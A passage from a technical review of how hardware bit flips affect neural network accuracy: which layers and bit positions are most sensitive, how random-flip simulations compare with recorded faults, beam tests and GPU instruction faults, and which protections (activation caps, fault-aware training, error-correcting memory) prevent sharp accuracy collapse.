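The proposed explanation is that when a projection lengthens a list of numbers, it spreads an error over more of them and averages it out, while shortening the list concentrates the error. But these faults hit the output of each projection, after the multiplication had finished. An error in the up-projection's output therefore still has to pass through the down-projection, which, by this explanation, should concentrate it.

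The operations that follow a layer better explain its sensitivity. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues injected faults into the language model GPT-J-6B and arrived at the rule of thumb that a layer is critical if no scaling step or activation function follows it. An activation function follows the up-projection and can shrink some errors, but the down-projection's output goes straight into the running total that the residual connections carry to the end of the network.

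Comparing faults in attention's *queries* and *values* could help test whether list length determines the harm. Many models compute both with matrices of the same size, but they scale the scores they get from queries and don't scale the values in the same way. If list length determines the harm, faults in queries and values should do similar damage, whereas the *FT2* rule predicts more damage from faults in values. Phi computes both in one combined projection, so the results from Huang and colleagues can't show which prediction is correct.

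### Harm per flip and harm per layer

Like a whole network, a layer can be sensitive because each flip in it does a lot of harm, or because it is large enough to receive many flips. Huang and colleagues measured the harm per flip by injecting one fault per trial into a chosen block. Applying the same bit error rate to every layer measures both effects together.

Wen and colleagues introduced bit errors into one type of component at a time in three models that solve maths problems. The models failed at the lowest bit error rates when the errors were in the attention or feed-forward weights. They were less sensitive to errors in the *output head*, which gives every possible token a score, and least sensitive to errors in the *embedding table*, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With errors only in the embedding table, the models still solved some problems at much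 higher bit error rates.

Feed-forward weights typically made up over 60% of each model. At the same bit error rate, a component with 60% of the weights receives ten times as many flips as one with 6%. Size could therefore explain much of why feed-forward layers were among the first to fail. It explains less about attention, which was also among the first to fail but has far fewer weights.

One reason the embedding table is robust is that the model reads only the entries for tokens that occur in the text. One of the three models is based on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A text with 1,000 different tokens uses less than 1% of this model's embedding table, and flips in the rest have no effect because the model has a separate output head. Wen and colleagues instead suggest that the table is robust because it doesn't change after training and the model uses it only once,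 to encode the input, but the other weights don't change after training either.

Chai and colleagues ranked the output head as the most vulnerable component, ahead of attention and the feed-forward part. When a fault changed the head's output, the model's final text was wrong over 18% of the time in Qwen3-0.6B. The same rate for attention and the feed-forward part was roughly 3–6% across the models.

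Both rankings can be right. Suppose the feed-forward part receives 60% of all faults, of which 4.5% ruin the output, and the head receives 8%, of which 18% ruin it. Out of 1,000 faults, the feed-forward part then causes 27 failures and the head 14, although a fault in the head is four times as likely to ruin the output. The faults also differed between the two studies, since Wen and colleagues corrupted stored weights and Chai and colleagues corrupted single instructions.

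### Convolutional and fully connected layers

In a *fully connected* layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input. A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights at each position in the image.

In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of five image classifiers that use 16-bit fixed-point numbers. They injected faults into one layer at a time, giving each number in it a 1% chance of having a bit flipped, and tested the network on 512 photographs. Each score below averages the loss over weight and activation faults and over several fault patterns.

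| Network | Most sensitive layer | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Second convolution | 57.9 |
| ResNet-18 | First convolution | 39.3 |
| SqueezeNet | First convolution | 31.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | A 1 × 1 convolution in the second block | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | Final fully connected layer | 18.3 |

The number of weights in a layer can be a poor guide to its sensitivity. In AlexNet, faults in the first convolution lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on average, more than faults in any fully connected layer. The first convolution has about 23,000 weights and the largest fully connected layer has about 38 million, so a 1% fault rate damages about 230 weights in the convolution and 380,000 in the fully connected layer. But the network applies each of the convolution's weights at about 3,000 positions in an image, so one wrong weight distorts a whole map of activations.

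The first convolution is also furthest from the output, so later layers have the most opportunity to amplify its errors. The scores can't separate this effect from that of weight reuse. MobileNetV2 provides some evidence against a strong effect of depth, because errors in similar 1 × 1 convolutions in its 2nd, 7th and 14th blocks reduce accuracy by 20.4, 18.4 and 17.6 points. In VGG16, the most sensitive layer produces the class scores, so no later layer can correct them.

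### Weights and activations

Language models seem to lose more accuracy from faults in weights than from faults in activations. Sun and colleagues found this across their tests and traced the difference to how errors spread. When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a table with one row per token. A wrong weight corrupts a whole column of that table, so it affects every token. A wrong activation corrupts one entry in one token's row, and the next normalisation step can often contain the error before attention spreads it to other tokens.

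Weight faults also produced more garbled text. On the GSM8K maths problems, they left up to 13.28% of outputs with repeated or meaningless tokens, compared with about 1% for computation faults. Sun and colleagues always flipped two bits in a weight because they assumed error-correcting codes would repair a single flip, but computation faults that flipped two bits were still milder than weight faults.

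In some image classifiers, activations are more sensitive to faults than weights. In *Shift-and-Safe*, Toca-Díaz, Gran Tejero and Valero (2024) cite earlier findings of the same pattern in fixed-point accelerators, and so focus on the memories that hold activations. They simulated six classifiers with these memories at very low voltage, using fault patterns based on measurements from a real chip.

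The distribution of stored values may explain why activations are fragile. The 16-bit format must leave room for rare large activations. In SqueezeNet, for example, the highest bit below the sign bit is worth 32. But across the six networks, an average of 99% of activations had zeros in all three of the highest bits below the sign bit. A fault that turns one of those zeros into a 1 makes the activation larger than almost any the network normally computes.

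The way the hardware reuses memory may also matter. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, an activation fault happened once. In the simulated accelerator, two memories take turns holding the activations of successive layers, so a cell that fails at low voltage can corrupt a number in every second layer. Activations were therefore much more exposed to faults in the simulated accelerator. The two studies also used different number formats.

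### 8-bit values and 32-bit totals

Unused high bits are an even bigger problem in the 32-bit numbers of 8-bit networks. Vinck and colleagues attribute the greater sensitivity of 32-bit biases and running totals to these bits. This was the only sensitivity ranking that held in both of their networks.

Errors in these totals start out huge but shrink when the network converts each total back to 8 bits before the next layer. For example, the simple chip described earlier divides a total of 1,600 by 32 and passes on 50. Flipping any of the 20 bits worth 4,096 or more, out of 32, pushes the result outside the 8-bit range, so the chip clips it to 127 or −128. In an 8-bit activation of 50, only one of the eight bits can cause an error of 128. The 32-bit total is more fragile mainly because so many of its bits can push the result to the limit of the 8-bit range, not because the resulting error is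 much larger.

Biases have an additional weakness in convolutional layers because the layer adds the same bias at every position. A flip in a bias can push a whole map of activations to its limit, whereas a flip in a running total damages one position. But biases make up a small share of the stored bits. A convolution with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has about 4.7 million bits of weights and 8,192 bits of biases, so about one stored-parameter flip in 577 hits a bias.

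### Stored context and the first token

A language model's key-value cache seems less sensitive to bit flips than its weights. *KVNAND* (2025), a design for running language models from flash memory, reports that flips in Llama-3.1-8B's weights reduced its accuracy by more than 10% at much lower bit error rates than flips in the cache did.

*KVNAND* attributes this to *softmax*, the function that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1. An error in a stored key can change how much attention one earlier token receives, but that token's share can't exceed 1. Errors in stored values don't pass through softmax, but the model multiplies each value by its token's share. If 1,000 tokens have equal shares, an error of 100 in one value changes the result by 0.1. This may be why Huang and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with faults in keys (84.16%) and in values (84.28%).

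Size probably contributes as well. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, while its cache stores 65,536 numbers per token, or about 66 million for a 1,000-token text. If both use 16 bits per number and have the same bit error rate, the weights receive about 120 times as many flips as the cache. The cache would match the weights in size only at around 120,000 tokens, so a comparison on short texts is weak evidence about very long ones.

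The average also obscures differences between layers. Phi scored 82.50% on ARC with a flip in the cache of layer 8 and 73.33% with a flip in that of layer 9. Huang and colleagues suggest that some layers gather more important context than others. However, the scores match 99 and 88 correct answers out of 120, so the sample may have been small and part of the gap could be due to chance.

Studies disagree about how sensitive a model is to faults while it generates the first token. Huang and colleagues call this stage especially fragile, because on multiple-choice questions the first token decides the answer. On ARC, a computation fault lowered the three models' accuracy by an average of 2.90 points during first-token generation and 0.58 points during prompt processing. The *FT2* slides, by contrast, describe first-token generation as highly resilient.

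Huang and colleagues define the stage as only the step in which the model processes the last token of the prompt and chooses its first output token, while *FT2* includes the processing of the whole prompt. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, nearly all the arithmetic in this longer stage involves tokens before the last one, where each fault does less harm.

Processing that prompt also takes roughly 1,000 times as many operations as the final step, which generates the first token. A fault during the final step does five times as much harm on ARC as one during prompt processing, but if every operation is equally likely to fail, prompt processing causes about 200 times as much total loss (1,000 × 0.58 compared with 2.90).

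For longer answers, how much the first token matters depends on the task. On GSM8K, a computation fault lowered the score by 1.25 points when it struck during the first token and by 0.75 points when it struck at a random later step. On the HumanEval programming tasks, the drops were 3.95 and 0.44 points. Some of the HumanEval gap may come from the experiment's design. Huang and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per program, so some of the later faults may have struck after a short program was already complete.

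### The expert router

Huang and colleagues warn that one error in the router of a mixture-of-experts model can severely reduce performance. Sun and colleagues tested the typical effect by flipping two bits in router weights while a model translated German into English. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials. In 47.4% of those trials, at least one output token changed, so the fault affected the translation in about 37% of all trials.

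Router faults reduced translation quality only slightly, with BLEU, a score based on how closely a translation matches a reference, falling by an average of 2.1%. Sun and colleagues report an average loss of 2.28% across all their experiments, including those on other parts of language models, so a typical router fault seems no worse than a typical fault elsewhere. Individual faults can still be much more severe than the average. A few changed words can also do less damage to a translation than to a calculation.

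The same two studies differ on whether mixture-of-experts models tolerate weight faults better overall. On ARC, Huang and colleagues found that one flip did less harm in a mixture-of-experts model than in an ordinary one. Sun and colleagues found slightly more harm on ARC and another multiple-choice test, but less on translation and reading questions.

Sun and colleagues explain their result by the number of steps each answer takes. While the model processes a prompt, about a quarter of the tokens use a faulty expert, and attention spreads the error to the other tokens and can change which experts they use in later layers. A multiple-choice answer depends on that one pass. During a longer answer, the model often generates tokens without using the faulty expert. This doesn't explain why Huang and colleagues saw the opposite on ARC. They tested a different pair of models and flipped one bit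 instead of two, and either difference could be the reason.

### Rankings that carry over to other networks

Two causes of sensitivity appear in very different networks. One is a number format with far more range than most values need, as in 32-bit totals, fixed-point activations and the exponents of float16 weights. The other is a position in the network where no later operation limits the error, as in the last down-projection of a language model or the final layer of VGG16.

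A layer's depth is a less reliable guide to its sensitivity. The most sensitive layer was near the input in AlexNet and Llama-3.2-3B and near the output in VGG16 and Phi. Whether weights or activations are more sensitive depends on how often the hardware reuses a faulty value or memory cell, so it could change if the same network ran on a different chip.

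## Whether simulated random bit flips match real faults

Most published accuracy curves come from simulations that give every bit the same chance of flipping, independently of the others. Real faults cluster in weak parts of a chip, recur in the same cells and sometimes stop the program. Estimates based on random flips could therefore be wrong about how many faults a network can tolerate, or how much its accuracy will vary from chip to chip.

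### The case for random flips

Random injection is fast. Wen and colleagues sped it up more than 1,000-fold by flipping bits with ordinary array operations, and their study of language models took 3,200 GPU-hours. By comparison, simulating faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU took more than three million simulator-hours in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026), although the simulated chip had only two processing units and ran 63 short test programs instead of a neural network.

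In software, unlike in a beam test, the experimenter can also flip a chosen bit in a chosen layer, repeat the same pattern in another network, and compare every intermediate result with a fault-free run.

Assuming that bits flip independently also keeps the mathematics simple, but it limits where the results apply. Bacellar and colleagues consider their formulas most suitable for isolated memory faults, or for memory whose layout scatters neighbouring faults over unrelated weights. If a wire that selects a row of cells fails, or a burst flips many bits together, an error shared by an entire layer is more likely than the formulas predict.

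### Clusters of weak memory cells

Salami, Unsal and Cristal mapped the faults in an undervolted FPGA with 2,060 memory blocks of 16,384 bits each. At the crash voltage, the average block had between six and seven faulty bits (0.04%), but about 800 blocks had none and the worst had about 465. If the faults had been independent, about three blocks would have had none, and the worst would probably have had fewer than 20.

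The researchers recompiled their test design several times, which changed how it used the chip, but each physical block kept almost the same fault rate. They concluded that manufacturing variation caused the clusters. *FPGAVolt* (Arslan, 2020) reports that the fault rates of two boards of the same model differed more than fourfold, and that their fault maps were entirely different.

Arslan also sorts one board's blocks into four groups. The last column converts the fault rates into counts.

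| Share of blocks | Average share of faulty bits | Average faulty bits per block |
|---|---|---|
| 36.3% | 0% | 0 |
| 52.3% | 0.03% | 5 |
| 9.4% | 0.24% | 39 |
| 1.8% | 0.86% | 141 |

A small layer that fills one randomly chosen block would have 8.8 faults on average. If flips were independent, it would have 30 or more faults on fewer than one chip in ten million, and no faults on about one in 7,000. With the measured clusters, it would have 30 or more faults on about one chip in ten, and no faults on more than a third of chips.

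A layer that fills 500 blocks mixes good and bad ones, so its total varies much less. It would typically differ from the average by about 10%, compared with 1.5% for independent flips. Random injection is therefore most misleading for small layers, and some of them matter a great deal. Arslan rates the last of five layers in a digit-recognition network as 5.7 times as vulnerable as the first.

Clustering of faults can raise or lower the average loss of accuracy. If single flips cause the loss, clustering lowers the average because more layers have no faults. If the loss comes from small errors adding up, clustering can put more errors in one layer than it can tolerate, even at a fault rate that would be harmless if the faults were spread evenly.

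The degree of clustering is less certain than its existence. In Arslan's figures, the worst 1.8% of blocks contain about 29% of the faults, but in the same group's paper on undervolted digit recognition, 1.8% of the blocks contain more than 90%.

### Random flips compared with recorded faults

In *MoRS*, Yüksel, Salami and colleagues (2021) compared random injection with real faults. They took the recorded positions of faulty cells in undervolted FPGA memory and flipped the corresponding bits in the weights of two small image classifiers. They then repeated the test with two kinds of artificial fault map. A random map had the same number of faults and faulty blocks as the real memory, but scattered the faults evenly within those blocks. A more detailed map also imitated how the real faults were arranged in rows and columns.

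Accuracy with the random maps differed from accuracy with real faults by up to 23.2 percentage points, compared with at most 6.21 for the detailed maps. Fully independent flips might have matched real faults even less closely, because even the random maps confined the faults to a realistic number of blocks.

Random injection was least accurate for the networks that faults damaged most. The largest mismatch came from a digit classifier with 8-bit weights at 560 millivolts. With 4-bit weights, the random maps were off by about 3 points at 550 millivolts, and with binary weights by only 0.02, because the faults hardly affected the binary network.

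One reason is that the real faults tended to occur in the first cells of a row. A network therefore lost more accuracy when each weight's most significant bit was stored first than when it was stored last. Evenly scattered flips can't reveal this difference because they are equally likely to hit any cell in a block.

Random flips would also have shown the 4-bit classifier to be more accurate than the 8-bit one. With the real faults at the crash voltage, the 4-bit classifier was 62% accurate and the 8-bit one 14%, a gap of 48 points. If random flips had misstated each accuracy by 23.2 points, the gap would have shrunk by at most 46.4 points.

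*Flip-and-Patch* (Toca-Díaz, Hernández Palacios and colleagues, 2024) applied a recorded fault map to the activations of ten image classifiers in a simulated accelerator. At 540 millivolts, 0.45% of the 16-bit activations had faults only in the lower eight bits, and another 0.45% had faults only in the upper eight. Faults in the lower half caused a minor loss of accuracy in one network and none in the others. Faults in the upper half cut accuracy to an average of 32.7% of its normal value. High-bit faults therefore do more harm even when their locations come from a recorded fault map rather than random placement.

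These two studies report different fault patterns within a row. Yüksel and colleagues found that faults in the same 16-cell row were most often eight cells apart, which would put them in different halves of the row. But only 0.004% of the activations that Toca-Díaz and colleagues examined had faults in both halves. Both findings can be right only if the papers assign cells to numbers differently. Both studies rely on fault maps from the same research group, so most of this evidence about clustering comes from a few boards made with one 28-nanometre process.

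### Faults in a GPU's instructions

Tests that flip bits only in weights and activations leave out faults in the rest of the machine. In a January 2026 study, Chai and colleagues instead flipped bits in the registers of an NVIDIA A100 GPU while it ran six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. A tool recorded the instructions that the GPU executed, picked one at random, and flipped a random bit in one of the registers that instruction read. The researchers made 4,000 runs per model, with one to eight faults per run, and counted any change in the output tokens as an error.

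The average share of runs that crashed or gave a different output rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight, and most of these runs crashed. In a separate single-fault test, only 1.1% of runs finished with a wrong output, so crashes seem to have outnumbered silent errors by nearly twenty to one.

The high crash rate comes from the work a GPU does besides multiplying weights. It uses integer arithmetic to calculate where each number is in memory, and a bit flip in that calculation can produce an address that doesn't exist or that the program isn't allowed to use. Chai and colleagues traced more than 90% of the crashes to invalid addresses, registers or instruction operands.

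Address errors also caused 11% of the silent errors. In one case, the GPU computed the correct value and then wrote it to the wrong place. Injecting faults into weights and activations does not reproduce the crashes or the misplaced values, because the software changes a number but not where it is stored.

If each instruction fault has about a 20.6% chance of crashing the program, only 10% of runs with ten faults will finish, and only 1% of runs with twenty. An accuracy curve based on thousands of flips per run can therefore describe bad memory attached to a working processor, but not a GPU with that many instruction faults, because almost no runs would produce answers to score.

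The chance of a crash depends on the hardware and on where the faults are. Sraw and Deepak M C (2021), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems*, injected faults into a working FPGA accelerator and reported that with 16 faults, slightly more than 1% of runs halted.

In the GPU study, as in simpler experiments that flipped bits in stored weights, one bit position seems to account for most of the silent errors. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit register gave a wrong output in about 24% of runs for the GPT-2 and Llama models, while flipping low bits did so in less than 1%. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in 32, so that bit would contribute about 0.75 percentage points to the overall 1.1% rate of wrong outputs.

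### Defects that corrupt many values

Chai and colleagues still flipped isolated bits, as a particle strike might. A permanent defect in a circuit can cause a very different pattern of errors. Tung and colleagues simulated such defects by holding one internal connection at 0 or 1, then compared the program's output with the correct output. They recorded about 600 million wrong values.

Of these values, 50.7% were zero, 48.3% were wrong but otherwise ordinary numbers, and 1% were infinities or NaNs. Among the ordinary wrong numbers, at most 40% had a single flipped bit, whichever part of the chip was faulty. The exponent bits flipped least often, probably because the exponent circuits are simpler.

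Simulating faults as uniform single-bit flips overestimates how often defective logic produces an enormous number and underestimates how many values one defect can damage. Defects in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of a processing unit's output, and the wrong values recurred at regular intervals because the GPU handles its work in groups of 32 threads.

The test setup may partly explain the large share of zeros. The output memory started out filled with zeros, so a skipped calculation left a zero in place. In a running network, the same location might hold a number from an earlier calculation, which could do more or less harm than a zero.

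### Rates per bit and events per hour

Wen and colleagues injected bit errors at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, chosen to cover four kinds of hardware. They give a typical rate of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for server memory with error correction, citing a 2009 field study by Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber. For on-chip memory, they give 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ at normal voltage, without a citation, and 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ at reduced voltage. The reduced-voltage range comes from a 2017 study by Ganapathy and colleagues, which examined memory running near its threshold voltage. For hardware exposed to radiation, they give 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, citing 2021 work by Sullivan and colleagues on soft errors in GPU main memory.

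None of these rates has a unit of time. For low-voltage faults this makes sense, because the same cells fail whenever the chip reads them. Particle strikes, however, add flips as time passes. If each bit has a chance λ of flipping per hour, the bit error rate t hours after loading a clean copy is about

p ≈ λt

A model with 112 billion bits and a λ of 10⁻¹² flips per bit per hour would average 0.11 flipped bits after an hour and about 81 after 30 days without a reload. Treating 10⁻¹² as a fixed bit error rate would give 0.11 in both cases.

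The table lists the reported rates beside results from injection experiments. The last hardware rate comes from the two boards that Salami, Unsal and Cristal tested.

| Bit error rate | Hardware | Injection results in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | Server memory with error correction | A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 0.1 to 1 flips |
| 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ | On-chip memory, normal voltage | Llama-3.1-8B falls to chance level |
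| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | On-chip memory, reduced voltage | ResNet-50 falls to near zero in most runs |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Hardware exposed to radiation | Small floating-point digit classifiers fall to chance level |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | FPGA memory at the crash voltage | About 5% of copies of the 8-bit OPT-125M collapse |

The range in the second row can't be taken literally. If one in a billion bits were wrong whenever a chip used its on-chip memory at normal voltage, Llama-3.1-8B would perform at chance level on ordinary hardware, and it doesn't. The range may describe something else, such as flips accumulated over a long period, but we can't tell without a source.

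Wen and colleagues' range of fault rates for reduced voltage is far from an upper limit. In the FPGA measurements, the worse board was still running at a fault rate about 6,500 times the top of that range.

### Beam tests and defective chips in service

Beam tests and field reports usually count events, such as wrong outputs per hour, instead of flipped bits. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Google researchers exposed TPU chips to a 67-megaelectronvolt proton beam. When the chips ran complete workloads, silent corruption occurred about once per 14.4 to 20 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), depending on the workload. Memory errors that the error-correcting code could detect but not repair occurred once per 44 rad.

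The researchers expect a shielded chip in low orbit to receive about 150 rad a year. At one silent corruption per 17 rad, each chip would have about nine a year. If it ran one inference per second, roughly one answer in three million would be affected. A training job that used a thousand such chips would be a greater concern, because together they would have about one silent corruption an hour.

These figures can't be converted into a bit error rate because the researchers had no reliable count of corrected single-bit errors. The memory reported those errors only above a threshold that the researchers couldn't change.

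At nine events a year, two silent corruptions in the same inference would be extremely rare. Experiments that inject one fault per run are therefore a better guide to particle strikes than the steep part of an accuracy curve, where the network has many flips at once. The steep part is more relevant to undervolting and to weights that are not reloaded for a long time.

On the ground, defective chips are a major source of silent errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports tests of chips already known to cause such errors. For AI accelerators running training jobs, the median rate was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours, or one every 45 days. For ordinary processors, it was 820,000 per billion chip-hours. Based on the beam-test estimate, a healthy TPU in orbit would have about a million silent corruptions per billion hours, close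 to the median for defective accelerators on Earth. The two studies define an event differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

The medians don't measure how common defective chips are. Tung and colleagues cite two training runs that give some idea of the effect on large systems. Silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions during the training of Llama 3, which used up to 16,000 GPUs, and it occurred every week or two during the training of Google's Gemini. Both figures include only cases that someone noticed.

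A defective chip also tends to repeat its errors. A faulty multiplier may corrupt the same part of every calculation it performs, whereas randomly placed flips hit different parts of the network in each trial.

### A beam test that injection did not reproduce

In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) compared simulated bit flips with faults caused by a real neutron beam. They tested a *spiking* network, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, while it read handwritten digits. The network ran on an FPGA that stored its configuration in flash memory, which resists radiation, and the researchers triplicated the control circuits around the network. These precautions made flips in the network's own memory the most likely cause of any loss in accuracy.

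Accuracy stayed steady in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of six runs lasting more than four hours. The researchers estimate that about three of the 10,240 weight bits in use flipped per hour, or about 14 in a long run.

Nijsink and colleagues then simulated flips at the measured rate. When they added 20 or 40 hours' worth of flips at a time, accuracy declined gradually. Early drops appeared when they added 120 hours' worth at a time, or about 360 flips in the bits in use. Fourteen random flips in the weights therefore seem unlikely to explain what happened in the beam, and they suspect faults in parts of the chip that their simulation left out.

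Two abrupt drops are too few to identify the cause. The network was also still learning during the long runs, so a fault elsewhere could have made it overwrite good weights. Even so, the simulation did not reproduce the most serious failures, although it had the correct rate for the faults it covered.

### Experiments that would settle the remaining questions

The finding that errors in high-order bits are especially harmful has held up best. It appears with random flips, recorded low-voltage faults and faults in GPU instructions. Estimates of the fault rate at which a network's accuracy collapses are much less reliable, as are predictions for a particular chip or for a small layer that might be stored in a bad block of memory.

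For memory faults, researchers could run the same network on several dozen undervolted chips whose faulty cells they had already mapped, and record the accuracy on each one. They could then simulate each chip in three ways, using its exact fault map, the same number of faults placed at random within the same blocks, and the same number placed at random anywhere in memory. If the exact maps did not reproduce the measured accuracy, faults outside the mapped memory would have to be involved. If the exact maps reproduced it but the random faults did not, comparing the two random versions would show whether knowing which blocks are weak is enough to predict accuracy.

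Research on defective processors still needs to connect the damage in the circuits to a network's answers. Tung and colleagues outline an injector that would insert zeros, invalid values and multi-bit flips at the rates they measured, in the same repeating positions, but they didn't test it on a neural network. Comparing its effects with those of single-bit flips that corrupt the same number of values, on the language models that Chai and colleagues used, would show how much the pattern of errors matters.

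## Which protections remove the sharp drop, and what that shows about its cause

A protection against faults blocks one step between a flipped bit and a wrong answer, so adding it shows whether the collapse in accuracy depends on that step. If the network then keeps its accuracy at fault rates that previously caused a collapse, the step was necessary. For example, slowing the clock in undervolted chips removed the timing faults, and accuracy no longer collapsed. If accuracy still collapses, but at a higher fault rate, a second cause is responsible.

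### Limits on the size of activations

*FT-ClipAct* (2019) found that AlexNet's accuracy stayed close to normal at low fault rates but dropped drastically at higher ones, and proposed capping the network's activations. A year later, Chen and colleagues described Ranger. To set its caps, they ran each undamaged network on about a fifth of its training data and recorded the largest output of every activation function. Ranger then replaced any larger value with that maximum.

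Capping only the activation functions can still let large errors through. Suppose one function's outputs are capped at 10 and the next one's at 1,000. If a fault between them turns a 2 into 1,026, the second cap reduces it only to 1,000. Ranger therefore also applies the cap of 10 to simple steps that follow the first function, such as taking the maximum of several neighbouring values.

In six image classifiers, a single flip in a computed value changed the answer in 14.92% of trials without Ranger and 0.44% with it. In two of the classifiers, two to five flips changed the answer in 47.55% of trials without Ranger and 0.87% with it. Ranger did not lower any network's accuracy when there were no faults, and it increased the arithmetic by only about 0.5%.

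The capped values were still wrong, so most of the harm came from their size. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing out-of-range values in one classifier with random values inside the range, and its accuracy stayed the same. These networks used fixed-point numbers, which shows that values can become harmfully large without any exponent bits. But Chen and colleagues assumed that other methods protected the memory, did not test faults in the final layer, and injected at most five flips at once.

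Ko and colleagues tested a related idea at much higher fault rates. Their system, RangeGuard, divides a number's possible values into ranges and stores check bits for the range instead of the number. If a flip moves a number into another range, the memory controller replaces it with a typical value from the original range. It doesn't correct smaller errors that leave the number in the same range.

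Most unprotected copies of the language model Llama-3.2-1B had collapsed by a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹. With RangeGuard, the model kept its accuracy up to 10⁻⁶, where about 20,000 bits of its weights are wrong, and lost only a little at 10⁻⁵. Errors that changed a number's range were therefore necessary for the early collapse. Because RangeGuard both caps large values and restores numbers that have become too small, this result doesn't isolate the effect of large values.

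Ranger's caps on activations made almost no difference in a test by Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. They simulated particle strikes on six small networks with 8-bit weights, which predicted quantities such as house prices. Over a wide range of fault rates, the faults typically added 99% as much prediction error with the caps as without them. A flip in an 8-bit weight probably seldom pushes an activation past its normal maximum, so the caps had few values to limit. Yet nearly all of the networks were no better than untrained ones when 30–40% of the bits were wrong, so networks can evidently collapse without out-of-range values.

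Errors inside the normal range can also be too large for a language model to tolerate. *CREATE* describes an agent that plays the game Minecraft, with a language model as its planner and a smaller network as its controller. A circuit that cleared out-of-range results wasn't enough to protect the planner. A few of the planner's activations are naturally very large, which makes the normal range wide, so an error can be much larger than most activations and still fall within that range. Protecting the planner also required transforming the weights to spread these large activations more evenly.

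The placement of the caps also matters. *Global Clipper* (2024) reports that Ranger's caps were not enough in transformers that detect objects in images, because attention can spread an error from a linear layer across the whole image. The paper proposes extra limits for the linear layers.

### Training with random faults

If fragility comes partly from training, changing how a network is trained should make it sturdier, even if its structure and number format stay the same. Stutz and colleagues tested this with their 8-bit classifier of small colour photographs. They first improved how it rounded and stored its weights. They then added *weight clipping*, which kept every weight between −0.1 and 0.1 during training. Finally, they also flipped a random 1% of the weight bits at each training step. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each version misclassified.

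| Version | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved storage only | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| With weight clipping | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| With clipping and random flips in training | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |

The sharp rise in mistakes disappears from this range of fault rates, but fault-free accuracy falls by 0.58 percentage points. Clipping alone provides about 94% of the improvement at the two highest rates.

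Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping protects the network by creating redundancy. Training rewards high confidence, which a network with small weights can reach only by using more of them. The smaller size of the weights does not explain the protection, because the range of the number format shrinks with them and a flip is just as large relative to the weights. To test the redundancy explanation, they trained some networks to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%. With a looser clipping limit of 0.15, this raised the error rate at a 1% flip rate from 13.08% to 29.40%. Running out of redundancy is therefore a good explanation for the collapse of this 8-bit network.

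On handwritten digits, fault training made a larger difference. With 2-bit weights and 12.5% of the bits flipped, a network with clipping alone got 90% of the digits wrong, which is chance level, while one that was also trained with random flips got 0.9% wrong.

Training on one fixed pattern of faults gave worse results. A network trained with the same 2.5% of bits always flipped misclassified 7.87% of photographs under that pattern. When only 1% of bits were flipped, all from the same pattern, it misclassified 14.14%. The network had apparently come to rely on some of the errors. A network trained on random flips also worked with fault patterns recorded from two real chips.

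Vinck and colleagues report smaller gains from fault training. Allowing a 1% reduction in accuracy, fault training let their small digit-recognition network tolerate over 50% more faults and MobileNetV2 tolerate three times as many. Accuracy without faults did not change. They trained a separate network for each number of faults, so the results don't show how one fault-trained network behaves as faults accumulate.

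They also assumed that hardware protected the 32-bit biases and running totals. Flips there produced such large numbers that the scale factors became unstable during training. This test therefore shows that networks can learn to tolerate flips in 8-bit values. It doesn't show that they can learn to tolerate enormous errors.

### Memory that corrects single flips

Error-correcting memory repairs some stored bits before the network uses them, so testing it shows how much of the loss comes from isolated flips. Salami and colleagues tested the common error-correcting code, which can correct one flip or detect two in a 64-bit word, on undervolted FPGA memory. At the crash voltage, the code could correct more than 90% of the faults and detect, but not correct, another 7%.

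With error correction, the digit-recognition network misread 3.12% of digits at the crash voltage, compared with 6.15% without correction and 2.56% without faults. Correcting just over 90% of the faults removed about 84% of the mistakes the faults had added, roughly as expected if the loss is proportional to the number of faults. The network's accuracy had not collapsed even without correction, so the result applies to the early, gradual part of the loss.

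As faults accumulate at lower voltages, more words contain at least two. If every bit flips independently with probability p, the probability that a 64-bit word has two or more flips is

1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ − 64p(1 − p)⁶³

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of no flips and of exactly one.

| Bit error rate | Words with at least one flip | Words with two or more flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.64% | 0.002% |
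| 0.1% | 6.2% | 0.19% |
| 1% | 47% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99% |

When 0.01% of bits are flipped, the error-correcting code repairs nearly every damaged word. At 1%, it fails on more than a quarter of them, and at 10% it repairs almost none.

The error-correcting code fails at a lower fault rate when faults cluster in the same word. At the fault rate in the FPGA memory, about 4% of faults would share a word with another fault if flips were independent, but the measured share was at least 7%. Ko and colleagues describe how one defective driver in high-bandwidth memory can corrupt 32 bits at once. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, or about once every 18 hours.

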